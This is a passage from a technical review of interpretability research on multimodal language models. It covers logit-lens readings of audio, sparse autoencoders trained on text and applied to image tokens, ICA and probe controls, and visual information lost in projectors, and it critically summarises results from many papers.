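The models also predict words that the speaker has not said yet. After a spoken "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the logit lens showed "London". *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (Chang, Chang et al., 2026) reports similar predictions in PersonaPlex, a model that can listen and speak at the same time. When a user had reached the word "their" in "their pros and cons", the middle layers decoded to "own" and "pro". A decoded word that is not in the transcript so far may therefore be a prediction rather than an error, but scores based on matching the current word will count it as a failure.

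### Naming other sounds

The logit lens can often identify the source of sounds that are not speech. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which accepts text, images, video and sound. Words such as "drill", "horse" and "keyboard" appeared at audio positions, mostly in the last five layers. Words for actions, such as "typing", appeared less consistently, and descriptions such as "rock music" were rare.

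The researchers then gave videos the wrong soundtrack. The model's captions scored 23% for describing the sound, compared with 60% for normal videos, but the decoded words scored 61%. The caption and decoded-word scores are not fully comparable, because a long list of words is more likely than a caption to mention the right sound. Still, the captions described the sound better when the researchers blocked attention to the video in the deeper layers. The model evidently had usable information about the sound that the conflicting video kept out of its captions.

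In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much the decoded words depend on the recording by changing the sound while keeping the question and its four possible answers the same. They picked the answer that ranked highest at any audio position in the middle layers of Qwen3-Omni. This answer was correct 40% of the time with the real recording, 32% with a different recording of the same kind and 22% with silence. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

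The recording affects the decoded words only weakly. With real audio, the right answer had a median rank of 2,297 among about 152,000 vocabulary items, so someone who read only the top few words would usually miss it. In the clips the researchers examined closely, a relevant concept was readable at only 4–30% of the audio positions.

The best examples are much more impressive than the average results. For a clip about a US president who had to resign, the decoded words included "water", "gate", "scandal" and "Nixon", although the model's transcription was garbled. The model may have inferred the scandal from other details, or the speaker may have mentioned it.

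A score that counts only English words will miss relevant labels in other languages. Although the clips and prompts were in English, 38.5% of the top-ranked words were Chinese. These words were not just noise, since the Chinese word for music ranked first in 30% of music clips and 6% of other clips. English-only scoring may have lowered Qwen2-Audio's result in Billa's test, where the decoded text mixed several languages.

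Words that become readable only in the last layers may appear too late to affect the answer. Fan, Li and colleagues took ten clips for which Qwen3-Omni answered correctly with sound and incorrectly without it. They then patched activations at the audio positions from the run with sound into the run without it. Patching the middle layers corrected nine of the ten answers, while patching only the last fifth of the layers corrected none.

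### Emotion, language and speaking style

Emotion and spoken language do have names, so a word-based tool could in principle report them. Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *AudioLens*, looked for them at the end of prompts such as "The speaker's emotion is", rather than at the audio positions. At each layer, they checked whether the right label scored higher than the alternatives. They then calculated an average depth at which the attribute becomes readable,

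l* = Σ sₗ · l / Σ sₗ

where sₗ is the amount by which the accuracy at layer l exceeds a threshold slightly above chance. The table gives this depth, followed by the accuracy of the model's final answers.

| Model | Gender | Language | Emotion | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2 | 23.9 / 85% | 26.2 / 92% | 28.8 / 34% | 27.5 / 19% |
| Qwen-Audio | 25.6 / 67% | 28.0 / 89% | 30.9 / 43% | 29.0 / 68% |
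| Qwen2-Audio | 24.4 / 86% | 28.6 / 90% | 29.9 / 64% | 28.2 / 89% |

Gender became readable first and emotion last in all three models. Attributes that became readable earlier tended to have higher accuracy, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because the model has more layers left to refine its answer. The correlation was −0.75 in DeSTA2, but in the other two models it was statistically significant only without the results for gender. However, an attribute that is easy to recognise might become readable early and be answered correctly for that reason alone.

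When the final answer was right, the correct label generally rose relative to the other labels with depth, but when the answer was wrong, the correct label often ranked first at some middle layer and then dropped. Part of this pattern is automatic, because the top label in the last layer is the model's answer. The earlier peak is more informative, since it shows that later layers sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In DeSTA2, adding the vector from such a layer back in five layers later improved animal recognition by 16.3% in relative terms, which is probably about three percentage points from a starting accuracy of about 19%.

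Accuracy usually fell when Yang and colleagues prevented the last prompt position from attending to the audio. The model therefore seems to retrieve the attribute from the audio positions only when it is about to answer. A readout from the last position shows only the information the model retrieved, not everything that was available at the audio positions.

In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how well linear probes could identify speaking style from a model's internal representations. They used recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad and whispered, so the words gave no clue to the style. On speakers who were not in their training data, the probes identified the style 79% of the time after the projector in Qwen2-Audio and 81% in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, compared with 14% by chance. In Qwen2-Audio, accuracy stayed at 78–80% throughout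 the language model.

But when the researchers asked Qwen2-Audio to describe the tone of voice, it was right only 20% of the time, compared with 54% for Qwen2.5-Omni. It identified whispering in 1% of the whispered recordings, compared with 94% for Omni. The scoring was somewhat harsh, since it marked Omni wrong for sometimes calling sad speech "sleepy". That can't explain Qwen2-Audio's failure with whispers, because the question listed "whispering" as a possible answer. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) reports results for emphasis that fit this pattern.

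Koduru and colleagues think that Omni does better because it also learned to produce speech, while Qwen2-Audio learned to produce only text. This is plausible, but the two models also have different projectors and language models.

In these studies, word-based tools recover many of the main words in speech and the sources of many other sounds. They often lose the small words and the word order that a sentence's meaning depends on. At audio positions, they only occasionally show emotion or style, and they cannot express exact pitch or loudness. Probes show that the vectors still contain much of this missing information.

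How much it matters that a reading leaves out the speaker's voice depends on the model. Qwen2-Audio described the tone the same way in all seven styles for 31% of the sentences, while Omni did so for only 0.6%. Such a reading might therefore still explain many of Qwen2-Audio's answers, but it would miss information that regularly changes Omni's answers.

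## Sparse autoencoders trained on text and then shown images

Most of the tools in the previous sections label a vector with words from a list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can give a fuller description, because it splits a vector into many features, and a feature can represent something that no single word expresses. Researchers have trained SAEs on the text activations of several open models and published descriptions of the features, so trying them on images takes little extra work. But a feature that represents bridges in text may represent something else when an image vector activates it.

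In 2024, Anthropic researchers applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that accepts images as well as text. The SAEs had been trained only on text, but some of their features also responded to images, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025, *Line of Sight*).

An example like this shows that some image content lies along a direction learned from text. It doesn't show how many features carry over to images, or how much of an image vector the text features leave out. The bridge feature could fire on a photograph of the bridge even if the SAE missed most of what the vector contained. Training on images may also have adapted the language model.

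### Text features in a frozen model

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) ruled out that last possibility by freezing the language model. They connected CLIP's image encoder to the chat version of Gemma-2-2B and trained only one matrix between them. Each picture became 256 visual tokens. Because Gemma's weights stayed the same, the researchers could use Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained on text activations from Gemma-2-2B.

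At each layer, they applied that layer's SAE to the visual tokens and measured the average squared reconstruction error and the share of the SAE's features that were active. To check whether the features fitted the picture, they removed those that respond to a large share of inputs, took the three remaining features that were most active at any visual token, and asked GPT-4o whether at least one of the three features' descriptions strongly matched something in the image. For comparison, they repeated the measurements on text that contained the relevant information about each picture.

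In the early layers, the SAEs reconstructed visual tokens poorly and needed more features than for text. All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26, where matching descriptions also became much more common. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image vectors gradually turn into language features, and that the encoder's output is a poor match for the early layers. The model could use the images throughout, but less well than a fully trained model could. It correctly answered 73% of yes/no questions about whether an object was present, compared with 87% for LLaVA-1.5.

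The lengths of the vectors might explain part of the early mismatch, since image vectors are often much longer than word vectors. If an SAE recovers 90% of the squared length of every vector, a vector of length 1 leaves a squared error of 0.1, while a vector of length 40 leaves a squared error of 160. The second error is 1,600 times as large, even though the SAE describes both vectors equally well.

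Longer vectors can also activate more features in Gemma Scope, because each feature activates only above a learned threshold. Venhoff and colleagues don't report vector lengths, so it is unclear how much this matters in their model.

The feature descriptions are better evidence, because they depend mainly on which features are most active rather than on the size of the activations. Still, the test was fairly generous, since an image passed if one of three descriptions was suitable. A high score would therefore not mean that most of the 256 tokens had sensible features. As with LatentLens, a shuffled-image control would show how often the descriptions match by chance.

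Layer 18 is also close to the depth at which Gemma-2-2B's word vectors shift from representing the current word to representing the next one. The late layers may turn image content into candidate output words, as they do with text. If so, text features could appear at image positions in those layers, whatever form the content took earlier.

### Training the projector to suit the SAEs

In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether other models behave the same way. They combined three image encoders (CLIP, DINOv2 and I-JEPA) with Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, again training only a matrix. Both Gemma models showed the late convergence. In Llama, the reconstruction error stayed high at every depth and the rate of matching descriptions stayed low. So late convergence does not occur in all language models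 that receive projected images.

The researchers then changed how they trained the projector. Their method, VISTA, adds the SAE's reconstruction error to the usual loss for predicting the answer:

L = L_answer + (1/|M|) Σₗ ‖SAEₗ(hₗ) − hₗ‖²

The sum runs over a set M of layers, here the first five, and over the visual tokens. The encoder, the language model and the SAEs are frozen, so training can reduce the error only by changing the projector. The error falls when features learned from text can reconstruct the image vectors more accurately.

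With this loss, the reconstruction error and the number of active features were close to those for text from the first layer onward, in both Llama and Gemma. The rate of matching descriptions roughly tripled on average for DINOv2 with Gemma-2-2B. It fell only slightly on unfamiliar kinds of images, for example from 63% on pictures like those in training to 58% on a set that included clipart, sketches and paintings.

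Part of the improvement in reconstruction may again come from shorter vectors. The added loss uses the plain squared error, so the projector can lower it either by shortening its vectors or by making them more text-like. This wouldn't explain why the descriptions fit the pictures better, but it makes the error curves harder to interpret. A projector trained with a penalty on vector length alone would be a useful control.

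### Removing and replacing objects

Kravets and colleagues also tested whether the features affect the model's answers. They used 100 COCO photographs and selected the visual tokens inside an object's bounding box. To remove a cat, they subtracted the SAE's direction for "cat" from those tokens in the first few layers. To replace it with a dog, they added the direction for "dog".

A language model then scored the new description of the picture: 0 if the edit failed, 1 if the edit worked but the description added details that were not in the picture, and 2 if the edit worked and the description added no such details. The table shows the average scores for models trained without and with the added loss, along with their accuracy on two ordinary benchmarks, GQA (varied questions about photographs) and POPE (questions about whether objects are present).

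| Encoder and language model | Removal | Replacement | GQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 + Gemma-2-2B | 0.22 → 1.43 | 0.06 → 1.46 | 43.5% → 42.1% | 76.6% → 76.3% |
| DINOv2 + Gemma-2-9B | 0.22 → 1.46 | 0.04 → 1.49 | 47.4% → 47.3% | 83.8% → 83.2% |
| DINOv2 + Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 → 1.29 | 0.02 → 1.56 | 41.0% → 51.6% | 76.6% → 84.2% |
| CLIP + Gemma-2-2B | 0.46 → 0.40 | 0.38 → 0.18 | 43.0% → 41.0% | 81.6% → 79.3% |
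| CLIP + Gemma-2-9B | 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.03 → 0.62 | 49.6% → 44.2% | 83.1% → 76.4% |
| CLIP + Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 → 0.08 | 0.02 → 0.18 | 41.3% → 44.5% | 76.3% → 79.2% |

With DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, removal worked in 96 of the 100 pictures, compared with 12 without the added loss. But in 49 of those 96, the model also invented something. After the researchers removed a cat from a couch, for example, the model described a person in a white shirt and a red scarf sitting there. Subtracting a concept leaves nothing sensible in its place, and the model seems to fill the gap with a plausible guess. Replacement worked in fewer pictures, 87, but the model invented nothing in 59 of them.

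The difference between the two versions may exaggerate the effect of the training. Both received a push of the same size, but image vectors may be longer when the projector trains without the added loss, in which case the push would change their direction less. Kravets and colleagues could check this by scaling the push to the length of each vector.

The added loss helped much less with CLIP, probably because CLIP often stores information about an object in tokens outside the object's location in the image. In Gemma-2-2B, the token that most strongly activated an object's feature lay inside the object's bounding box 93% of the time with DINOv2, 70% with I-JEPA and only 20% with CLIP. Editing the tokens inside the box would then miss the tokens that hold this information. When the researchers edited all the tokens instead, the CLIP model described unrelated scenes.

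This result could still be consistent with that of Neo, Ong and colleagues, who found that information about an object mostly stays near its own positions in LLaVA-1.5, which also uses CLIP. Their test measured which tokens the model needed to name the object, whereas this one looked for the strongest activation of a text feature. A few tokens that summarise the whole picture could have the strongest activations even if the details the model uses remain in place.

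On measures of ordinary performance, most of Gemma-2-2B's scores dropped slightly, while most of Llama's rose, sometimes by a lot. Kravets and colleagues suggest that the constraint acts as a regulariser, keeping the projector from learning needlessly complicated solutions. Shorter vectors may also have helped, since Li, Xue and colleagues had improved LLaVA-1.5's benchmark scores by normalising its image vectors.

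VISTA builds a more readable model rather than explaining an ordinary one. Its steering results are good evidence that a language model can use image vectors made of text features. They don't show that image vectors have this form unless the projector is trained to produce it, and the results for Llama suggest that they often don't. Developers can use the method when they build a model, but an auditor can't use it on a finished one, because retraining the projector would change the vectors the auditor wants to explain.

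### Choosing the layer of the SAE

Both studies applied each layer's SAE to visual tokens at the same layer, which suits words but may not suit images. Krojer and colleagues found that image vectors at the input already resembled word vectors from the middle layers. An SAE for layer 1 has features for words that have gained almost no context, so it could fail on an image vector that an SAE for layer 12 would describe well. The high error would then come from the mismatch between layers, not from a lack of meaning in the image vector. This is an inference from experiments on different models, not a measured result.

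The direct test is to apply a mid-layer SAE to visual tokens at the input. A researcher could try the SAE for every layer on the same input vectors, after rescaling the vectors to the typical length of word vectors at the SAE's own layer. A suitable measure is the fraction of variance unexplained,

FVU = average ‖h − ĥ‖² / average ‖h − h̄‖²

where ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction and h̄ is the average of the vectors. Dividing by the spread of the vectors makes the errors of long and short vectors comparable. If the inference is right, the FVU should be lowest for SAEs from the middle layers, and their features should fit the picture better than the features from layer 1. Word vectors at the input should show the opposite pattern. If every SAE fails on the image vectors, the problem lies elsewhere.

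The choice of layer is unlikely to explain everything. If image vectors barely change through the early layers and resemble words at layer 12, a same-layer SAE should start to work at about layer 12. But the measures converged only at layer 18 in Gemma-2-2B and never in Llama-3.1-8B, even though LatentLens had found readable labels for most visual tokens in two models built on the similar Llama-3-8B.

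Vector length could explain the difference between the tools. Length affects an SAE but not LatentLens, and a few image vectors in those Llama models were extremely long. The test therefore needs to include rescaling, because without it a mid-layer SAE could fail even if it had the right features.

### One concept, two directions

Even with a suitable layer and length, text features may fit images only partly. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examined this in CLIP and three similar models by training one SAE on image vectors and another on caption vectors. For each of 65 kinds of object, such as elephants, they found the feature in each SAE that best detected it, then compared the two features' directions.

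The average cosine distance was 0.511, or a cosine similarity of about 0.49, so the directions are clearly related but far from identical. The separation between the image and text clouds may produce some of this difference, since the result of a similar comparison by Schrodi and colleagues depended heavily on how they corrected for that separation.

The researchers then worked out what such a difference does to an SAE trained on both kinds of vector. Take a concept with direction φ in images and ψ in text, both of length one, and let ρ be the cosine between them. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction can rebuild both exactly. If it uses one shared feature, the best compromise lies halfway between φ and ψ. The squared cosine between this compromise and either original is (1 + ρ)/2, so the share of the squared length that it loses is

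1 − (1 + ρ)/2 = (1 − ρ)/2

With ρ = 0.49, the shared feature loses about 26%. Training that rewards only reconstruction therefore favours two features for one concept, if the SAE has room for them. A researcher looking for features that respond to both pictures and words may find few, even if the model represents the same concepts in both.

The same calculation suggests how well an SAE trained only on text would reconstruct an image vector. Such an SAE has a feature for ψ but none for φ. Suppose the feature's strength is the dot product of the image vector with ψ. For an image vector φ, the strength is ρ, and the reconstruction ρψ recovers ρ² of the squared length. With ρ = 0.49, the reconstruction recovers 24% and leaves 76% unexplained.

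The "dog" feature could therefore be the most active one for a picture of a dog even if the SAE fails to reconstruct most of the vector. This could reconcile the bridge feature in Claude with the large errors in Gemma's early layers. However, the figure of 0.49 comes from CLIP-type models, and the residual stream of a language model may differ.

Adding a loss that pushes the SAE towards shared features doesn't remove the difference in direction. In the simplified model, a weak push changes nothing, and a strong one forces both directions into a single feature and worsens reconstruction. Lee, Kwon and colleagues instead keep the two SAEs separate and match their features afterwards, without changing the features' directions, by pairing those that tend to be active for the same picture and caption.

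They tested this by searching for a picture's caption using only the SAE features. With the matched SAEs, the top result was correct 16.0% of the time, compared with 6.1% for a single SAE trained on both kinds of vector. Adding Kaushik and colleagues' group-sparse loss to the single SAE raised its accuracy to 7.1%, but also raised its reconstruction error for the pictures and captions from 0.090 to 0.105. The matched SAEs had an error of 0.089. Matching might also let researchers transfer a description from a text feature to the matching image feature, though they would have to check that the two represent the same concept.

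### Training on both kinds of token

Rajaram and colleagues trained SAEs directly on both image and text positions at five layers of LLaVA-NeXT, whose developers had also trained the language model on images. Each SAE had about 32,000 features. When the researchers replaced the image vectors with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's benchmark accuracy fell only slightly, so the SAEs had captured most of the image information needed to answer the benchmark questions.

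Replacing the vectors at all positions lowered accuracy almost to chance. Rajaram and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which was mostly captions, whereas the benchmarks used more complex multiple-choice questions. SAEs evidently don't transfer perfectly even between two kinds of text.

Human raters then judged, for a sample of features, whether the images and texts that activated each one had the same meaning. The share of features with matching meanings rose with depth. This fits the late convergence in Gemma, although here the language model had also been trained on images.

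The shared features may appear too late to have much effect. Rajaram and colleagues found that the model still wrote coherent descriptions when they set the image vectors to zero after layer 12. They suggest the model has moved the image information to text positions by then, but a coherent description can still be wrong about the picture. They also found that steering vectors derived from text changed the model's descriptions no more than random ones did, which fits VISTA's poor results without the added loss.

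An SAE can reconstruct image vectors well and still have unclear features. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained SAEs on text and image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and measured how consistently each feature represented a single concept. At layer 15, the average score was 0.869 for text and 0.492 for images. A feature for a park bench, for example, might also respond to grass. The two scores may not be fully comparable, because pictures may be more or less similar to one another than pieces of text are.

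They then changed the training so that related, neighbouring patches tend to share features. With this change, the overlap between the patches that activate a feature and the corresponding region of the picture rose from 0.516 to 0.594. The SAE still explained more than 99% of the variance. A low reconstruction error alone therefore doesn't show that an SAE has divided a picture into meaningful parts.

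### Which positions to train on

In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on different positions. They started with SAEs for text-only language models and continued training them on activations from the multimodal versions of those models, using 50,000 picture-question pairs. They trained one version only on text positions, another only on image positions, and a third on both. The text positions come after the image, so attention can bring visual information into their vectors.

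In LLaVA-MORE, a model based on Llama-3.1-8B, the SAEs trained on text positions had the lowest FVU, and their features stayed close to their original directions. Training on image positions, alone or with text, turned the features away from those directions, more in early layers than in deeper ones. Randomly initialized SAEs had the highest FVU. Part of the difference in FVU may arise because the vectors at image positions are harder to reconstruct.

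A feature that has turned far from its original direction may no longer fit its old description, so researchers who adapt a text SAE to image positions may have to describe many of its early-layer features again. That would remove much of the benefit of reusing the SAE. The closer match in deeper layers differs from what Kravets and colleagues found in Llama. This may be because LLaVA-MORE's developers trained the language model on images, while Kravets and colleagues kept theirs frozen.

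Batra and colleagues used the SAEs trained on text positions to find features that multimodal training had changed. They identified the features whose directions had rotated the most and that also responded to images, then selected those that were more active for a particular kind of question. To test a feature, they removed its direction from the text positions in every layer but did not edit the image positions.

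Removing one of the top features lowered accuracy on questions about where objects are by an average of 10 to 15 percentage points in the three models tested. Accuracy on general questions about images changed by at most 1.5 points. Removing randomly chosen features had almost no effect. In LLaVA-MORE, removing the top features of an SAE initialized with random weights also had almost no effect.

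These averages come from the features with the largest effects among hundreds of candidates, each tested on examples that activated it strongly, so a typical feature probably matters less. Still, the results show that features first learned from text can help explain how a model answers questions about pictures. They describe what happens to visual information after it reaches the text tokens, but they don't explain the image vectors themselves.

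One comparison suggests that many of these features gained their role during multimodal training. Removing a feature for "right side of" lowered accuracy by only 2 points in a version of PaliGemma 2 that had been trained on images but not yet trained to follow instructions about them, compared with 31 points in the instruction-tuned version. The original description of an SAE feature may therefore be accurate but leave out what the feature now does.

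### Separate features for images and text

Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, divide an SAE's features into three banks. One bank can be active only at image positions, another only at text positions, and the third at both. An additional loss encourages a picture and its accompanying text to activate the same features in the shared bank.

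This design suits concepts that have related but different directions in images and text. A shared feature can represent what the two directions have in common, and the separate banks can represent the rest. If the two separate parts are unrelated, a cosine of 0.49 would mean the shared part accounts for about half of the squared length.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the shared features scored 0.239 on a measure of how well the images and texts that activate a feature agree in meaning, compared with 0.160 for an ordinary SAE trained on both images and text. This comparison gives the new design an advantage, because the researchers scored only its shared features but all the features of the other SAEs. The new design also did best in another comparison with matched budgets.

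The shared features can be used to check whether a picture supports an answer. Let T be the set of shared features active in the answer and V the set active anywhere in the image. The grounding score is

|V ∩ T| / |T|

or the share of the answer's features that the image also activates. In all three models tested, objects that were really in the picture had higher scores than objects that the model had invented.

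Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues then used the score to choose which of two answers a model should learn to prefer. This training lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions that contained an invented object from 53% to 19% on one benchmark. Training on preferences based on GPT-4V's ratings lowered it only to 44%. But training with the score also reduced coverage, the share of objects really present that the model mentioned, from 51.8% to 48.0% on another benchmark. When the training used the model's own answers, coverage fell only to 51.0%, and 23% of descriptions contained an invented object.

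The score is more useful for checking whether objects are present than for checking how they relate to each other. A feature counts as supported if any part of the image activates it. For a picture of a man feeding a horse, the claim that the horse is feeding the man could activate many of the same features as the correct description and receive a similar score. The researchers note that the two sentences might still score differently because the features come from vectors that include context, but they have not yet tested this.

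## Probes and unsupervised directions: what words leave out

Some properties of a picture are hard to express in words, such as how far away a surface is, or which of four points in one photograph matches a point in another. Researchers can look for such properties without using the model's vocabulary. They can use a probe to test for a property they choose in advance, or an unsupervised method to find directions first and then work out what each one represents. Either approach can find information that the model never uses.

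### Directions found without labels

In *Beyond the Vocabulary*, Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) applied independent component analysis (ICA) to visual tokens. For example, if two microphones each record a mixture of two speakers' voices, ICA separates the voices by looking for combinations of the recordings that are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the other. Mixtures tend to follow a bell curve more closely than the original signals do, so the software searches for directions whose scores look least like a bell curve.

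For a visual token h, the score on component i is

sᵢ = wᵢ · (h − m)

where m is the average visual token at that layer and wᵢ is a direction that ICA has found. A component for zebras would give most patches a score near zero and a few patches a very high one. Because the method subtracts the average, an offset that all image vectors share has no effect here.

Kitano and colleagues ran ICA separately at each layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. They used 740 COCO photographs, ten for each of 74 kinds of object, without any text, and extracted 740 components per layer. To interpret a component, they looked at the 100 visual tokens that scored highest on it. In Qwen, some components responded to broccoli or zebras, some to the upper left or lower right of the picture, and some to black regions. The researchers identified colour components only by looking at examples, so they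 give no count of them.

The other two properties had explicit criteria. A component counted as object-selective if most of its top 100 tokens showed the same kind of object. It counted as position-selective if the standard deviation of those tokens' coordinates was smaller than the region that one visual token covers.

In all three models, object-selective components were common in the shallow layers and became rarer towards the middle. They became more common again in the deeper layers of Gemma and LLaVA but stayed rare in Qwen. Position-selective components became much more common in Qwen's deeper layers, while the other two models had fewer of them and showed little change with depth.

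The logit lens, by contrast, usually reveals little in shallow layers. Kitano and colleagues did not run it on their own pictures, so this comparison is indirect, but it suggests that early layers contain information about objects in a form that the unembedding matrix doesn't match. A probe had also indicated this in GLM-5.2.

A weakness of the object criterion is that the top tokens can all come from one picture. LLaVA has 576 tokens per picture, so a zebra that fills a fifth of one photograph can supply all 100 top tokens. A component that responds only to that photograph, perhaps because of its lighting, would then count as a zebra component. This is a real risk because there are as many components as pictures. One control would be to rename the objects at random in each picture, so that a zebra becomes a "bus" in one and a "sofa" in another. Components tied to a single picture would still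 pass, while components that respond to zebras in many pictures would fail.

The position criterion is very strict. If a component responded equally to the whole left half of a picture, the horizontal standard deviation would be

0.5 / √12 ≈ 0.14

of the picture's width, but a LLaVA token is only 1/24, or about 0.04, of the width. The component would fail even though it clearly encodes position. The threshold is looser for Gemma, whose tokens are 1/16 of the width. Qwen has about as many tokens per picture as Gemma, so the threshold probably doesn't explain the difference between those two models.

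A position component may also have little to do with the picture. The models receive information about each token's position, so the same component might appear for a blank image. The component shows that the vectors encode a patch's location, but not that they encode how objects are arranged.

Kitano and colleagues point out that fewer object components need not mean less information about objects, since the information may be spread over several directions. They found that Qwen's trends held with 74 and 265 components and with five random seeds, although the percentages changed with the number of components. They did not test whether changing any component affects the model's output.

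### What a probe's accuracy can show

ICA doesn't use the object labels, so it can't learn the categories from them. A probe is trained on labels, so it may learn a task that the model's vectors don't encode. For example, if a vector only identifies the word, a powerful probe trained to tell nouns from verbs can memorise which words are nouns and score well on new sentences that contain the same words.

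Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to detect this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The model had no reason to encode these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

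A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control has a selectivity of 5 points. One that scores 95% and 70% has a selectivity of 25 points and is better evidence, despite its lower accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, which is a reason to prefer simple classifiers.

Selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a language model with random weights, and accuracy dropped substantially. If the control measured only the probe's ability to memorise, changing the model should have made little difference. Low selectivity may therefore reflect rich detail in the vectors rather than an overly powerful probe.

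Image patches don't repeat the way words do, so researchers often shuffle the labels instead. To test whether luck could explain the results, *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) retrained each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers and compared its real score with the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. The paper also warns that a score near the shuffled level doesn't prove the information is absent, because a better probe might find it.

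Another option is to keep the probe the same and vary its input. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) trained identical probes to recover a depth map from the visual tokens at each of 36 layers, in a vision-language model and in a version trained to control a robot. The probe was a fairly complex network that might have estimated depth from general features of the images. If so, its scores should have been similar across layers and models, but they were lower for the robot version at every layer.

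None of these controls can detect a shortcut in the pictures. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) trained probes to count one to nine objects from the vector at the last text token of four vision-language models. Three of the four types of probe, including two simple ones, scored above 80%, although the smallest model answered only 24–30% of the questions correctly. The researchers conclude that the models often encode the right count and still give the wrong answer. But most of the pictures showed objects of a fixed size on a white background, so a probe could have learned to read the covered area, which grows with the number of objects. Shuffling the labels would also break the link between area and count, so the shuffled score would be low even if the probe relied on area.

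Interventions test whether a direction affects the model's answer. For the smallest model, El-Shangiti and colleagues added the difference between the probe's direction for the correct count and its direction for the model's own answer. Accuracy rose from about 27% to 46% on one set of pictures and by 6 to 8 points on two others, whereas random directions never helped. These directions evidently do affect the answer. But the researchers used the correct count to choose the direction, so they supplied the information that the model was supposed to have. A fairer test would push towards the count that the probe predicts, without using the correct answer.

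*Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction does not test whether a model needs the information it encodes. Other directions may still contain that information, and a newly trained probe could find it there.

### What the projector discards

Some visual information may already be lost in the projector. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, measured what changes at this step in LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL. For each picture, they found the k most similar pictures before and after projection and calculated the overlap:

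R = (number of neighbours in both lists) / k

The overlap was around 50% in LLaVA and Idefics2 and about 10% in Qwen2.5-VL. A changed list of neighbours can be better or worse than the original, so the researchers tested the vectors by using them to search for photographs of the same bird species. The table gives the share of searches with a correct match among the top five results.

| Model | Before the projector | After the projector |
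|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| Idefics2 | 30.8% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.7% | 26.4% |

Qwen2.5-VL had the lowest overlap, yet its search results improved the most. The paper's text reports a 41.4% drop for LLaVA, but these figures imply a relative drop of about 21%.

Li and colleagues also trained a second network to reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the projected ones. The average error on COCO was 0.09 for LLaVA, 0.80 for Idefics2 and 1.07 for Qwen2.5-VL. Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL likely lose some information because their projectors shrink the input. Idefics2 reduces each image from about 664,000 numbers to 262,000, and Qwen2.5-VL from 737,000 to 516,000. LLaVA's projector increases the count from 590,000 to 2.4 million.

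However, the reconstruction network may be responsible for much of the error. Li and colleagues rescaled the vectors by their standard deviation, so if the reported error is an average over coordinates, a network that always guessed the average vector would have an error of about 1. Qwen2.5-VL's error would then mean that the reconstruction had failed completely. Its projector can't be discarding everything, though, because the model can answer questions about pictures. The choice of network also matters. For the same LLaVA vectors from one dataset, the error was 0.05 with a simple network and 0.24 with a transformer. Li and colleagues used transformers for the other two models, and they acknowledge that they can't separate loss in the projector from a failure to learn the reconstruction.

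The reconstruction errors may still show which details LLaVA is likely to misread. When asked for the fifth number in a photograph, LLaVA misread an 8 as 18, and the patches showing the 8 were among the ten with the largest errors. Across a set of such questions, LLaVA tended to answer less accurately when the patches containing the answer had large errors. These errors need not cause the wrong answers, because small or blurred print could be hard both to reconstruct and to read.

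The projector seems to lose almost no information about broad categories of object. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) trained probes at several stages of two models and compared the probes with the models' written answers on photographs of common objects.

| Model | Probe on the encoder | Probe after the projector | Probe on the response | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 57.6% | 38.0% |
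| InstructBLIP | 98.0% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 70.0% |

The main drop comes after the projector in both models. In InstructBLIP, the information seems to reach the response stage without appearing in the written answer. By contrast, the paper found that the image encoders themselves captured spatial arrangement poorly. A better language model could not recover that information from their output.

### Information that the model does not use

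Training a probe is not always necessary. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared vision-language models with direct readings of their image encoders. These readings involved no training except in the depth task, for which they trained a separate network. In one of the other tasks, one picture has a marked point and a second picture has four. The direct reading computes the cosine between the encoder's vector at the first point and its vector at each of the four, then picks the highest. Because no classifier is trained, the usual objection that a probe may have learned the task itself does not apply.

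The main models connect four frozen encoders to the language model Vicuna. The table shows accuracy for two of the encoders. The blank-picture results show how well the DINOv2 model did when it had to guess from the question.

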